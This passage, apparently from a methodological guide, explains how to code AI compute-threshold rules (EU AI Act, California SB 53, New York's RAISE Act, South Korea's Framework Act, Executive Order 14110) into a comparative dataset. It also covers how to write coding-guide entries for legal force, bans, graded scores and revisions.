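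When a text contains no figure, the coder still has to record why. Japan's AI Promotion Act gets "no threshold". South Korea's Framework Act refers to a compute threshold but leaves the figure to a presidential decree, so the Act itself gets "set elsewhere" and a link to the Enforcement Decree. Neither should get a zero, because in a spreadsheet that would be a threshold that every model exceeds.

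### Definition, presumption and designation

In SB 53, the threshold is part of a definition. A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model, even if its developer shows that it is harmless.

By contrast, the AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The provider can submit arguments against this presumption with its notice, but it carries the burden of proof. It may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, but not that its safety measures have dealt with the risk. Its duties continue unless and until the Commission accepts its arguments.

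So the provider can contest the classification but still has to send the notice. "Rebuttable: yes" applies to the classification but not to the duty to notify, which is another reason to give each duty its own row.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists training compute as one of the factors the Commission must weigh, alongside the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data. A list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore not a list of models with systemic risk, since it may include models that the Commission has released from that classification and leaves out any that it has designated below the threshold.

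Summaries often lose the distinction between a presumption and a definition. INNOQ's *Classification of GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, a page in an online browser for the AI Act, turns the presumption into a definition by stating that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The page also prints a "Legal Text" of Article 51 whose wording differs from the official version, so a coder who checked the summary against it would still code the rule incorrectly.

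Schwab and colleagues sort definitions by five mechanisms, including "capability-based", for definitions with a quantitative threshold, and "designation-based". They would correctly class Article 51 as a combination of the two. But California's definition and Europe's presumption would both be "capability-based", and a compute project needs separate values for them because a company can contest only Europe's presumption.

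### Which operations count

Coders are most likely to disagree about this field, because laws often refer to "training" without listing what it includes. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, when the model learns from huge amounts of data. Synthetic data is training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one.

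Under the Commission's broader guidelines, a provider generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to produce private synthetic data, even data the provider discards. If the provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If it starts from existing weights or merges them into the new model, the compute used to produce those weights counts too.

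The exclusions are just as specific:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- safety tests and other evaluations
- research that helps only because people learned something from it
- the training of a parent model, when a smaller model learns from its outputs
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning

The guidelines apply a narrower counting rule to the 10²³ threshold, including only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The same model can therefore have two correct compute totals under one document. Coders should record the counting rule for each threshold, never for a whole law.

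California's statute counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It doesn't mention synthetic data. Executive Order 14110 referred only to the computing power "used" to train a model, which leaves open whether fine-tuning counts, so the correct code for the order is "not stated". Both thresholds are 10²⁶, but that doesn't justify filling the gap with California's rule.

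A loosely worded field can make two correct codes look contradictory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the AI Act and the executive order as "silent" on inference, the computation a finished model performs when it answers. Ansari is right that neither attaches duties to a model's use after release. But generating synthetic data is also inference, and the Commission's guidelines count it towards the threshold. A coder who took "treatment of inference: silent" to mean that no inference counts would be wrong for the EU. Separate fields for operations that count towards the threshold and duties after release avoid this confusion.

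The same paper explains why the counting rule needs so much detail. Ansari summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or let the finished model compute for longer when it answers. The Commission's rule on reused weights covers much of the first three. The rules on training compute don't cover the fourth. A dataset without a field for the counting rule would show two countries with the same threshold as equally strict, even if a developer could avoid one country's threshold by starting from an older model.

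### Conditions, filings, deadlines and consequences

Added conditions narrow a rule without changing its threshold. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These conditions can change between versions of a law. The RAISE Act required compute costs of over $100 million when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, but the amended Act uses revenue, as California does. South Korea's Enforcement Decree adds conditions about how advanced a system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. In all three cases, recording only "10²⁶" would overstate how many companies the rule covers.

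A reporting rule doesn't always address the party that must report. Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report "on an ongoing basis". A coder may mistakenly enter 90 days as the companies' deadline.

An authority's own publications don't belong in this field either. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but this doesn't oblige any company to disclose its compute to the public.

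A deadline is hard to interpret without the event that starts it. The EU's two-week deadline runs from when a model meets the condition or when the provider knows that it will. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before pre-training starts, so the notice can be due months before the model exists. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a safety incident. Both belong in a "deadline" field, but ranking them by length would be meaningless.

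Consequences also differ in ways that a yes-or-no field for fines would miss. An EU provider that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can classify the model on its own. A regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2026 sets out procedures for evaluating models and imposing such fines. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million applies to large frontier developers, so smaller developers must report incidents but face no matching penalty in that section. In South Korea, a company is fined for ignoring an order to correct a violation, not directly for failing to do its safety work.

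### More than one date

A coder asked for "the date of the rule" could reasonably choose any of four dates for the AI Act. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could fine providers from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Separate fields for entry into force, application and enforcement prevent this ambiguity.

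*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 revised the EU's schedule for several high-risk obligations. The Commission's consolidated text, which marks the 2026 changes, shows none in Articles 51 and 52. Someone who read only that Europe had delayed its AI Act might wrongly assume that the compute notice was delayed too.

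Prabhakar and colleagues also record a rule's legal force separately from what it requires. The compute fields need to separate the two as well, and the coding guide gives the values to use.

It also helps to record who can change the threshold, because a change may not require a new law. The Commission must update the EU's figure when technical progress makes that necessary. Until it does, the coded value stays at 10²⁵, whatever experts recommend. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission hadn't committed to one. The consolidated text of 27 July still has the original figure.

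### A reading test from Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 is no longer in force, but it is good practice material because it used a threshold of 10²⁶ twice, with different conditions. The coder has to determine whether the reporting requirement applied only to models trained in a single data centre.

Under the interim conditions in Section 4.2(b), companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

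Section 4.2(c) covered US cloud providers whose foreign customers used their machines to train large models. A model counted under this section if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster of the kind just described.

Coders misread these two passages because "and" joins different things in each. In section 4.2(b), it joins two kinds of thing that companies had to report, so a model qualified on its number of operations alone. In section 4.2(c), it joins two conditions that a single model had to satisfy. The single-data-centre condition therefore limited the cloud-provider clause and the definition of a cluster, but not the duty of developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations.

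A coder who has read both passages correctly will give different answers for the following two cases. In the first, a foreign company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on rented American machines, split between two data centres. The cloud provider has nothing to report under section 4.2(c), because no single data centre did the training. In the second, an American company trains the same model in the same way, and it has to report under the model clause.

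Published accounts can misstate the clauses of a reporting rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 as a reporting requirement for cloud providers. The order applied it to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster, including an AI company that owned its machines. The paper also names Executive Order 14179 as the revoking order, when it was 14148. Neither error affects the paper's argument about hardware, but anyone coding the rule from this account would enter wrong values in the dataset.

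In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have replaced the interim conditions. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models, dropped the single-data-centre condition for clusters and raised their network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have reported to the department every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months. The department never finalized the rule. Coders should cite it by date, because the department had also proposed a different rule, for cloud providers, in January 2024.

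### The completed table

The table applies the fields to the main compute rules as of December 2026. Values that come from guidance are labelled as such.

| Rule | Kind of duty | Threshold and effect | Operations that count | Added conditions | Who tells whom what, and when | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Threshold notice; compute report in guidelines | More than 10²⁵ FLOP; rebuttable presumption; designation possible below it | Cumulative training compute; details in guidelines | None | Provider notifies Commission within two weeks of crossing or knowing it will cross | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
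| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Compute report, on request | No threshold in Act; 10²³ FLOP in guidelines as a sign that a model is covered | For the 10²³ figure, compute that directly updates parameters (guidelines) | Some open-source models exempt | Provider gives technical documentation to AI Office when asked | As above | As above |
| California SB 53 | Scope threshold | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations; definition | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Developer reports safety incidents to Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
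| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Scope threshold; registration is borderline | More than 10²⁶ operations; definition | As in California | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Large developers register with a state office; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
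| South Korea, Framework Act and Enforcement Decree | Scope threshold | Set by decree: 10²⁶ FLOP | Cumulative training compute | Conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is | Operator submits results of safety measures to Ministry of Science and ICT | Order to correct, then a fine of up to 30 million won | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110, models | Threshold notice | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | Not stated | None | Developer reports training plans, security and test results to federal government, on an ongoing basis | None stated in order | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
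| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | Compute report | 10²⁰ operations per second | Not applicable | Single data centre; network above 100 gigabits per second | Holder reports location and total computing power | None stated in order | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, cloud providers | Threshold notice | More than 10²⁶ operations | Not stated | Foreign customer; trained on a cluster as in the row above | Cloud provider reports the training run to Commerce Department | None stated in order | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
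| US Commerce Department proposal, September 2024 | Threshold notice | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run; clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | Pre-training and fine-tuning are both training; unclear whether to add them | Clusters: network above 300 gigabits per second | US company notifies department every quarter | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | Proposed; never final |

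Only one rule in the table expressly required companies to report a compute figure unprompted. It covered clusters, and President Trump revoked it. Among the rules now in force, the EU's notice comes closest to such a requirement. Most of the 10²⁶ thresholds determine who must do safety work, so a count of "countries with compute reporting" based on thresholds would be far too high.

The Illinois row stays at "not coded" because, under the source rule, only the official text can be used to fill a cell. AEI's comparison groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws, but copying California's row on that basis would be risky. New York's law also resembles California's, yet it has a different incident deadline and a registration duty.

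### One model under several rules

Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads. For a standard large language model that uses all its parameters for every token, the Commission's guidelines give an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, roughly two to run the data through the model and four to work out how to adjust it. For this model the result is 6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

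In the EU, the provider must notify under any counting rule, because pre-training alone is nine times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider should know this before training starts, and has two weeks from when it knows to notify. The counting rule affects only the figure in the notice, which should be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP if all the post-training counts.

Post-training raises the model's total compute from 10 percent below California's 10²⁶ threshold to 10 percent above it. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the developer is a frontier developer. New York's rule gives the same result from January 2027. In South Korea, the word "cumulative" suggests that post-training compute counts too, but the developer would also have to meet the decree's other conditions.

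Executive Order 14110 didn't state whether stages after pre-training count toward its compute threshold. The Commerce Department's proposal described both pre-training and fine-tuning as training but applied the threshold to a "training run". A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ in fine-tuning would therefore cross the 10²⁶ threshold only if the two stages count as one run.

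Even a "post-training counts" field can be too coarse. Suppose the 2 × 10²⁵ of post-training compute consists of 0.8 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 0.9 × 10²⁵ for private synthetic data, and 0.3 × 10²⁵ for safety tests. The EU's rule excludes the tests, so the total is 1.07 × 10²⁶. Under California's list, a coder who leaves out synthetic data because the statute doesn't name it gets 9.8 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. A coder who treats the data as part of fine-tuning gets 1.07 × 10²⁶, just above it. The text supports either reading, so the dataset should record the ambiguity as well as the coder's chosen answer.

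Suppose a second company downloads the model and spends 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP adapting it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The original training used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is about 3.7 × 10²⁵ and the company is below it. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same work is then over the threshold, and the company has to notify the Commission.

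artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists the fixed figures as though they were how the one-third rule always works. A coder who relied on it would make the second company a provider even when the original compute is public. In California the company isn't a frontier developer, because the statute's definition looks at the computing power that the person itself has used or intends to use. Its 5 × 10²⁴ is a twentieth of the threshold.

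### Keeping estimates out of the legal codes

The figures in this example are exact because they are invented. Developers of real models often don't publish the number of parameters or tokens, so outsiders have to estimate them. A project should store those estimates in a separate table, never in the row for a law, because an estimate can be wrong when the coding of the law is right, and vice versa. For example, a wrong estimate that a model used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't change whether SB 53 counts fine-tuning, because that depends on the law's text.

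Even developers can't always calculate compute precisely, and the Commission's guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. For an estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁶, the range is 7.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.43 × 10²⁶. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but California's threshold falls within it. A coder can therefore be confident about one law and unsure about the other on the same evidence. A single entry such as "above threshold" can't show that difference.

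A small change in assumptions can also move a model across the threshold. The guidelines' second method estimates compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. On NVIDIA H100 chips, with the guidelines' assumption that they achieve 50 percent of top speed, the invented model's pre-training would take about 50 million chip-hours. Assuming 40 percent for the same chip-hours would lower the pre-training estimate to 7.2 × 10²⁵ and the total to 9.2 × 10²⁵, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold.

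The formula based on parameters overstates compute if it counts all the parameters of a model that uses only some of them for each token, as many recent models do. If the model has 500 billion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, pre-training takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the first answer and slightly below even the EU's threshold. Whether the model crosses that threshold would then also depend on post-training compute.

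Compute figures are rarely checked independently. According to Ansari's paper on hardware, the EU and the former US regime both relied on figures that companies reported themselves, and neither could verify them by technical means. A record of estimated compute therefore needs a low and a high value, the method, the stages included, the source and the date. The stages are the easiest to forget, but an estimate of pre-training alone doesn't give the total needed to apply a law that counts every stage.

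Keeping the two tables separate lets the project compare each estimate with each threshold again whenever either changes. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. If the Commission did so, the project would change one number in the legal table, and the invented model, now clearly above the European threshold, would be within the margin of error of the new one. If coders had instead written "model covered: yes" in the row for the AI Act, someone would have to work out which of those entries were based on the law and which on an estimate.

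## Writing a coding guide for criteria that need judgement

Coders can copy a threshold or a date straight from a law, but other fields require interpretation. Suppose a financial regulator publishes a guideline saying that banks "should" report AI failures. Under "legal force", one coder enters "not binding" because of the word "should", while another enters "binding" because banks rarely ignore the regulator that licenses them. Both understand the guideline but interpret "legal force" differently, so the coding guide needs an entry explaining how to code such cases.

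### What an entry contains

An entry starts with a question that the permitted values can answer, such as "Does the law state a penalty for failing to report?", rather than a topic such as "enforcement". It then defines the words the answer depends on, here "penalty" and "failing to report". The permitted values shouldn't overlap unless coders may choose several. Inclusions and exclusions cover cases that coders are likely to misclassify, and borderline examples apply the rule to real texts and explain each result. The entry also needs a default for texts that don't address the question, and it must specify which passage the coder has to quote.

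The default is easy to neglect. Schwab and colleagues code whether a company must share its risk assessment with an authority as "Yes", "No" or "Not specified". They report that fewer than a quarter of the provisions require sharing, that 65 percent "expressly do not", and that the rest are silent. Laws seldom state that a company may keep its assessment to itself, so many of those "No" codes probably stand for silence. If so, whether a silent provision is coded "No" or "Not specified" depends on the coder. One line in the entry would prevent this: "Enter 'No' only if you can quote the passage that rules out sharing."

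Requiring a quotation also stops coders from filling gaps with what they expect to find. Schwab and colleagues let coders record a type of risk only where a specific passage supports it, so coders can't infer the risk from the sector. For example, a rule doesn't get the code "financial risk" just because it addresses banks.

The guide also needs to state once, at the start, what counts as one record. Schwab and colleagues create one record for each section of an instrument, plus another for each additional party that bears the obligation. A section that requires both developers and deployers (the organisations that put a model to use) to test a system becomes two records. Without such a rule, coders who agree on every value can still report different totals.

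The table shows a complete entry for one part of what people call oversight. A working guide would add article numbers to the examples.

| Part | Entry: power to act on findings |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the body that receives an incident report or evaluation result order the developer to change, restrict or withdraw the model? |
| Definition | An order is an instruction that the developer has a legal duty to obey. The developer is the company that trained the model. |
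| Permitted values | Yes; compliance orders only; confirmed absent; coverage uncertain; not applicable (the law names no recipient). |
| Include | Powers in another article or a linked law; powers that a court must confirm. |
| Exclude | Powers to request information, publish findings or give advice; fines, which have their own field; powers that exist only in a bill or strategy. |
| Borderline examples | EU AI Office: yes, because it can require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. South Korea's science ministry: compliance orders only, because it can order a company to correct a violation. UK AI Security Institute: confirmed absent, because it tests models that companies choose to submit and has no power over their developers. Central Bank of the UAE: confirmed absent, because its power is over the banks that use a model. |
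| If the text is silent | Read the rest of the law and the law that set up the body. If neither grants the power, enter "confirmed absent". If you couldn't read both, enter "coverage uncertain". |
| Quote | The sentence that grants the power, with its article number. For "confirmed absent", list the laws you searched. |

The value "compliance orders only" exists for cases like South Korea. Without it, one coder would answer yes because the ministry can give orders, and another would answer no because those orders only enforce existing legal duties.

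Silence is coded as "confirmed absent" here because a public authority generally needs a legal basis to give orders. The same default would be wrong when coding whether fine-tuning counts towards a compute threshold, where silence should be coded as "not stated".

### Splitting a vague criterion

If the guide asks whether a country has "strong oversight", each coder will apply their own criteria. It is better to ask four narrower questions: Does the rule name a body that receives reports? Does the rule set a deadline for them? Can that body act on what it learns? Does the law penalise a company that doesn't report? As with the compute fields, coders can then cite a passage for each answer and see where they disagree.

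Schwab and colleagues similarly split each duty to report serious incidents into a recipient, a triggering event, a period and a consequence. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, six set a period in hours or days, 19 state no consequence, and only three state both a period and a consequence. Nobody could have recovered these counts if coders had only rated each duty as strong, medium or weak.

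But they go too far in arguing that a duty that lacks any of the four elements cannot be enforced in practice. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". That phrase sets no number of days, yet the Commission could still fine a provider that waited a year. Two guidelines from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, set a six-hour deadline but state no consequence for missing it. Only the Indian guidelines pass the deadline test, although a company's lawyers would worry far more about the EU law.

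Splitting a criterion into yes/no questions loses how its parts work together. A heavy penalty can make up for a vague deadline, but a short deadline is no use if there is nobody to report to. Adding up the "yes" answers treats every part as equally important and replaceable by any other. Researchers who want a total score have to decide how to combine the parts, and they can't justify that decision from the coding alone.

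Holistic ratings by experts work better for some questions, such as how hard it would be for a developer to avoid a country's rules. The answer depends on how definitions, exemptions and enforcement fit together, and often on how local courts interpret them. Holistic ratings make most sense when there are few countries and the project can find several people who know each legal system. The experts should rate independently, use a scale with a described example at each level, and write down their reasons. Even then, a reader can't trace a rating to a passage, and when one clause changes, the experts have to rate the whole regime again.

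A project can also both code the parts and ask experts for an overall rating. If the experts see the coded parts first, their ratings will be better informed, but their agreement with the coding will no longer be independent evidence that it is right.

A coding guide can also split categories too finely. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national strategies, drawing on a policy theory that distinguishes goals, objectives and aims. They merged all three into "policy-goals" because the definitions overlap and because strategy documents seldom contain the more operational kinds. This was sensible, since coders would otherwise have spent hours arguing over whether "become a leader in AI research" is a goal or an aim, and few readers would have used the answer.

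Some of the study's other results suggest which codes would be more useful if split further. Faveri and Bhasin found support for national AI research in 71 of the 74 strategies and ethical use of AI in 68. Codes that apply to more than nine in ten countries show that a theme is common, but they hardly distinguish one country from another. Researchers interested in differences would have to ask something narrower, such as whether the strategy commits a sum of money to research or names a body that will check for ethical use.

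### Legal force

Legal force means whether a provision binds those it addresses and what happens if they ignore it. Schwab and colleagues code it partly from the legal form of the whole instrument and partly from the wording of each provision. The legal form is the class the instrument received in the scope test (hard law, soft law, strategy or non-binding), which depends on its formal status, not its practical effect. Hard law covers statutes and the regulations made under them, and soft law is mostly official guidance and codes of practice.

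The main wording choices are "must", "should", "may" and a prohibition. "Should" is the difficult one to code. Schwab and colleagues code it as enforceable soft law if the body that issued it has enforcement powers, and as non-enforceable if it doesn't. The regulator's guideline to banks is therefore enforceable soft law, but the same sentence published by a ministry without enforcement powers would be non-enforceable.

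Coders can't assign this code from the wording alone, so the project needs a separate list of issuing bodies and their powers. Of the 144 bodies Schwab and colleagues recorded, about 48 percent have enforcement powers, 37 percent have none and 14 percent have limited powers. Their rule for "should" has only two outcomes, and they don't specify which one applies to a body with limited powers, so the coding guide entry should.

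The entry also has to define who counts as the issuer. Schwab and colleagues found 21 provisions in five financial-sector instruments and coded 15 of them as enforceable soft law. None of the 15 comes from the Indian instrument, because it is an advisory committee's report. But the Reserve Bank of India published that report, and a coder who treated the publisher as the issuer would have coded its recommendations as enforceable.

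Another weakness is that Schwab and colleagues code whether a body has enforcement powers as an institution, whether or not it uses them over AI. A data protection authority, for example, can fine companies for misusing personal data. If it recommended that developers test whether their models can help with weapons, coders following the rule would mark that recommendation as enforceable, although the authority might have no power over the subject. A stricter entry would record whether the issuer can enforce the specific recommendation against the party it addresses.

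Applied to all 382 provisions, the scheme gives these results:

| Code | What it covers | Provisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-enforceable recommendation | "Should", from a body without enforcement powers | 126 | 33% |
| Enforceable soft law | "Should", from a body with enforcement powers | 55 | 14% |
| Requirement | "Must" | 94 | 25% |
| Standing institutional mandate | A continuing task for a public body | 27 | 7% |
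| Prohibition | "Shall not" or similar | 64 | 17% |
| Reporting duty | An obligation to report | 9 | 2% |
| Permission | "May" | 7 | 2% |

Only 85 of the 382 provisions are in binding law, although this table classes 185 as requirements, mandates or prohibitions. Most of the 94 "must" provisions are outside binding law, for example in bills that no parliament has passed. Companies can also obey non-binding rules as if they were binding, as they do with Japanese ministry guidance.

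The categories also overlap. "Must" describes how firmly a provision is worded, while "report" describes what someone has to do. A sentence such as "providers must report incidents" fits both, but coders had to choose one value per record. Only nine of the 27 provisions on incident reporting are coded "reporting duty". Similarly, 127 provisions ban something, but at most 64 of them can be coded "prohibition". The rest use softer wording or express the ban as a requirement, so anyone who counted bans from this field would miss at least 63 of them.

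A second field records what stands behind each recommendation, and it isn't fully consistent with the first. In this field, 32 recommendations are "comply-or-explain" benchmarks from bodies with enforcement powers, which Schwab and colleagues describe as the only recommendations with an enforcement route. But the first field has 55 recommendations in the enforceable category, so at least 23 are enforceable in one field and have no enforcement route in the other. Some may be promises that a regulator made about its own future work, where there is nobody to enforce against. An automatic check for such combinations would have alerted the team to the mismatch.

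Coders can avoid most of these problems by recording three things separately. The first is legal form, which can be hard law in force, hard law not yet in force, soft law, strategy or proposal. The second is wording, which can be must, must not, should or may. The third is backing, which can be a stated penalty, an issuer that can enforce the provision, or neither. The subject of the provision, such as reporting, goes in a separate field. The EU's duty to notify the Commission of a model above its compute threshold is then coded as "hard law in force, must, stated penalty". The guideline to banks is "soft law, should, issuer can enforce". The duties on AI providers in Kenya's bill are "proposal, must", and coders also record any penalty in the bill as proposed. Readers who want a single category of binding rules can define it themselves and say how they did so.

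### Provisions that mention a risk, and kinds of ban

Policy documents often open with a warning about advanced AI and then regulate something else. The scope test therefore counts a provision only if it operates on a risk specific to general-purpose AI, not if such a risk merely motivated it. For example, a guideline might warn in its introduction that chatbots could help people make weapons, but only require every public office to keep a list of its software. That risk motivated the requirement, but keeping a list does nothing about it. A requirement that developers test whether their models help people make weapons would operate on the risk.

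Coders can apply the distinction by crossing out the words that name the risk and checking whether anyone's duty changes. In the first guideline nothing changes, since the offices still have to keep their lists. The duty in the second does change, because the developers no longer know what to test for.

Older laws that don't mention any technology need another rule. Schwab and colleagues accept them only if the text names a harm specific to general-purpose AI, such as voice cloning, as its target and expressly extends its rules to material that AI has generated or altered. A fraud law amended to cover cloned voices would pass, but an ordinary fraud law would not, even if prosecutors could use it against someone who cloned a voice.

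Bans need a different distinction, because rules aimed at the same harm can prohibit a capability, a use or an outcome. "Nobody may supply a model that can clone a real person's voice" bans a capability. "Nobody may use AI to imitate a voice in a sales call" bans a use. "Nobody may cause a person to lose money through an AI-generated voice" bans an outcome. Coders who are unsure can ask what an inspector would have to do to prove a violation. The inspector can test a model for a banned capability before release. Proving a banned use requires observing what people do with the model, and proving a banned outcome requires showing that the harm happened.

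Of the 127 bans in the dataset, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Schwab and colleagues chose three categories because a simpler division into behaviours and uses would have put almost every ban in the same group, since legislatures mostly regulate what people do.

They record whether a ban is absolute, conditional, a moratorium or a mere restriction separately from how it is enforced. Combining the two into a strictness score would have hidden that absolute bans are less likely than conditional ones to name a way to detect a breach. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 name none.

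### Present-or-absent rules and graded scores

Once a question is clear, the guide can have coders answer it with present or absent, or with a grade. Present-or-absent coding keeps each decision simple. But the guide has to specify how much text is enough, because one coder may code auditing as present after a single mention of audits, while another expects a duty to carry them out.

The choice of variables also matters, especially when they are averaged. One rubric, applied to 30 AI governance documents, has 67 present-or-absent variables in five dimensions. The enforcement dimension has 13 variables, and its average coverage was 37 percent. Two of the 13 cover whether a document specifies penalties and whether it specifies their type, so penalties count twice. Two others cover whether it identifies a gap in existing law and whether it proposes a change in legislation, which are things a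 reform proposal does. A statute with heavy fines could do neither and score lower on enforcement as a result.

The percentages in the same results are estimates that start from a neutral assumption, equivalent to adding one imaginary document with the feature and one without. A feature found in none of the 30 documents therefore gets an estimate of 1/32, or about 3 percent. The 3 percent reported for the type of penalty almost certainly reflects a count of zero, not one document in 30. Publishing the raw counts beside the estimates would make this clear.

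Graded scores can separate a passing mention from a real duty. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an online analysis of 21 governance instruments, scores a risk 0 if an instrument doesn't address it, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it has substantive provisions and 3 if it also has enforcement. Across eight areas of risk, 58 percent of the scores were 0, 30 percent were 1, 10 percent were 2 and 2 percent were 3. With a present-or-absent code, coverage would have been 42 percent if any mention counted, but 12 percent if only substantive provisions did.

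The analysis concludes that the dominant pattern is acknowledgement without action, but its figures don't support that, since the most common score is 0, which means no acknowledgement. It also reports as a limitation that the scale doesn't distinguish well-drafted provisions from poorly drafted ones at the same level. Because enforcement separates a 3 from a 2, a vague duty with a small fine scores higher than a precise duty without one. Averaging the scores, which gives 0.64 across the finer categories of risk, also treats the step from silence to a mention as equal to the step from a duty to an enforced duty.

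In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) use graded scores for a different purpose, to measure how strongly a policy aligns with each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A high score means that the policy emphasises the goal, not that the policy would work or that anyone should support it. The researchers argue that no such framework can be neutral, so its designers should publish the criteria and weights to let users compare them with their own priorities.

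The weights in their antitrust rubric show how much these choices can affect a bill's score. Interoperability and open standards carry 15 percent, mandatory data sharing 10 percent, and rules against exclusionary conduct, such as a platform favouring its own products, 5 percent. A bill that only requires open standards can therefore score up to three times as high as one that only stops platforms from favouring their own products. Many competition lawyers would choose different weights, and they can substitute their own because the weights are public. The antitrust rubric also includes enforcement capacity as a variable, which the rubrics for the other goals treat differently, so a bill's antitrust and safety scores are not fully comparable.

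When comparing what laws require, it is safer to record the facts first and calculate any grade from them. A coder records whether the text mentions the risk, whether it imposes a duty and whether it states a penalty, with a quotation for each. A formula then converts the answers into a whole-number grade from 0 to 3. If a reader thinks enforcement should count for more, only the formula has to change. Coders should assign grades directly only for qualities that can't be broken down into facts, such as how clearly a duty is drafted. For those qualities, the guide needs a sample passage for every grade.

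### Changing the guide after coding has started

New texts will raise cases that the guide doesn't cover, so the team will have to change it. The dataset could then contain records coded under different rules. South Korea might appear stricter than Israel only because the team coded South Korea before narrowing the definition of a duty, and Israel afterwards.

A changed rule obliges coders to revisit earlier records whenever it could have given any of them a different value. Often that is only part of the dataset:

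| Change to the guide | Records to code again |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording, or a new example that matches past practice | None |
| Two values merged into one | None, because a program can convert them |
| One value split into two | Every record with the old value |
| Narrower definition or new exclusion | Every record coded as having the feature |
| Broader definition or new inclusion | Every record coded as lacking it, including confirmed absences |
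| Different default for silence | Every record that used the default |
| New field | All records |

Broadening a definition usually takes the most work, because coders have to return to texts in which they recorded nothing. Schwab and colleagues, for instance, count an incident-reporting duty only if actual harm triggers it. If they decided to include near misses, they could keep their 27 reporting provisions as they are, but they would have to recheck the 78 confirmed absences, because any of those texts could contain a duty to report near misses.

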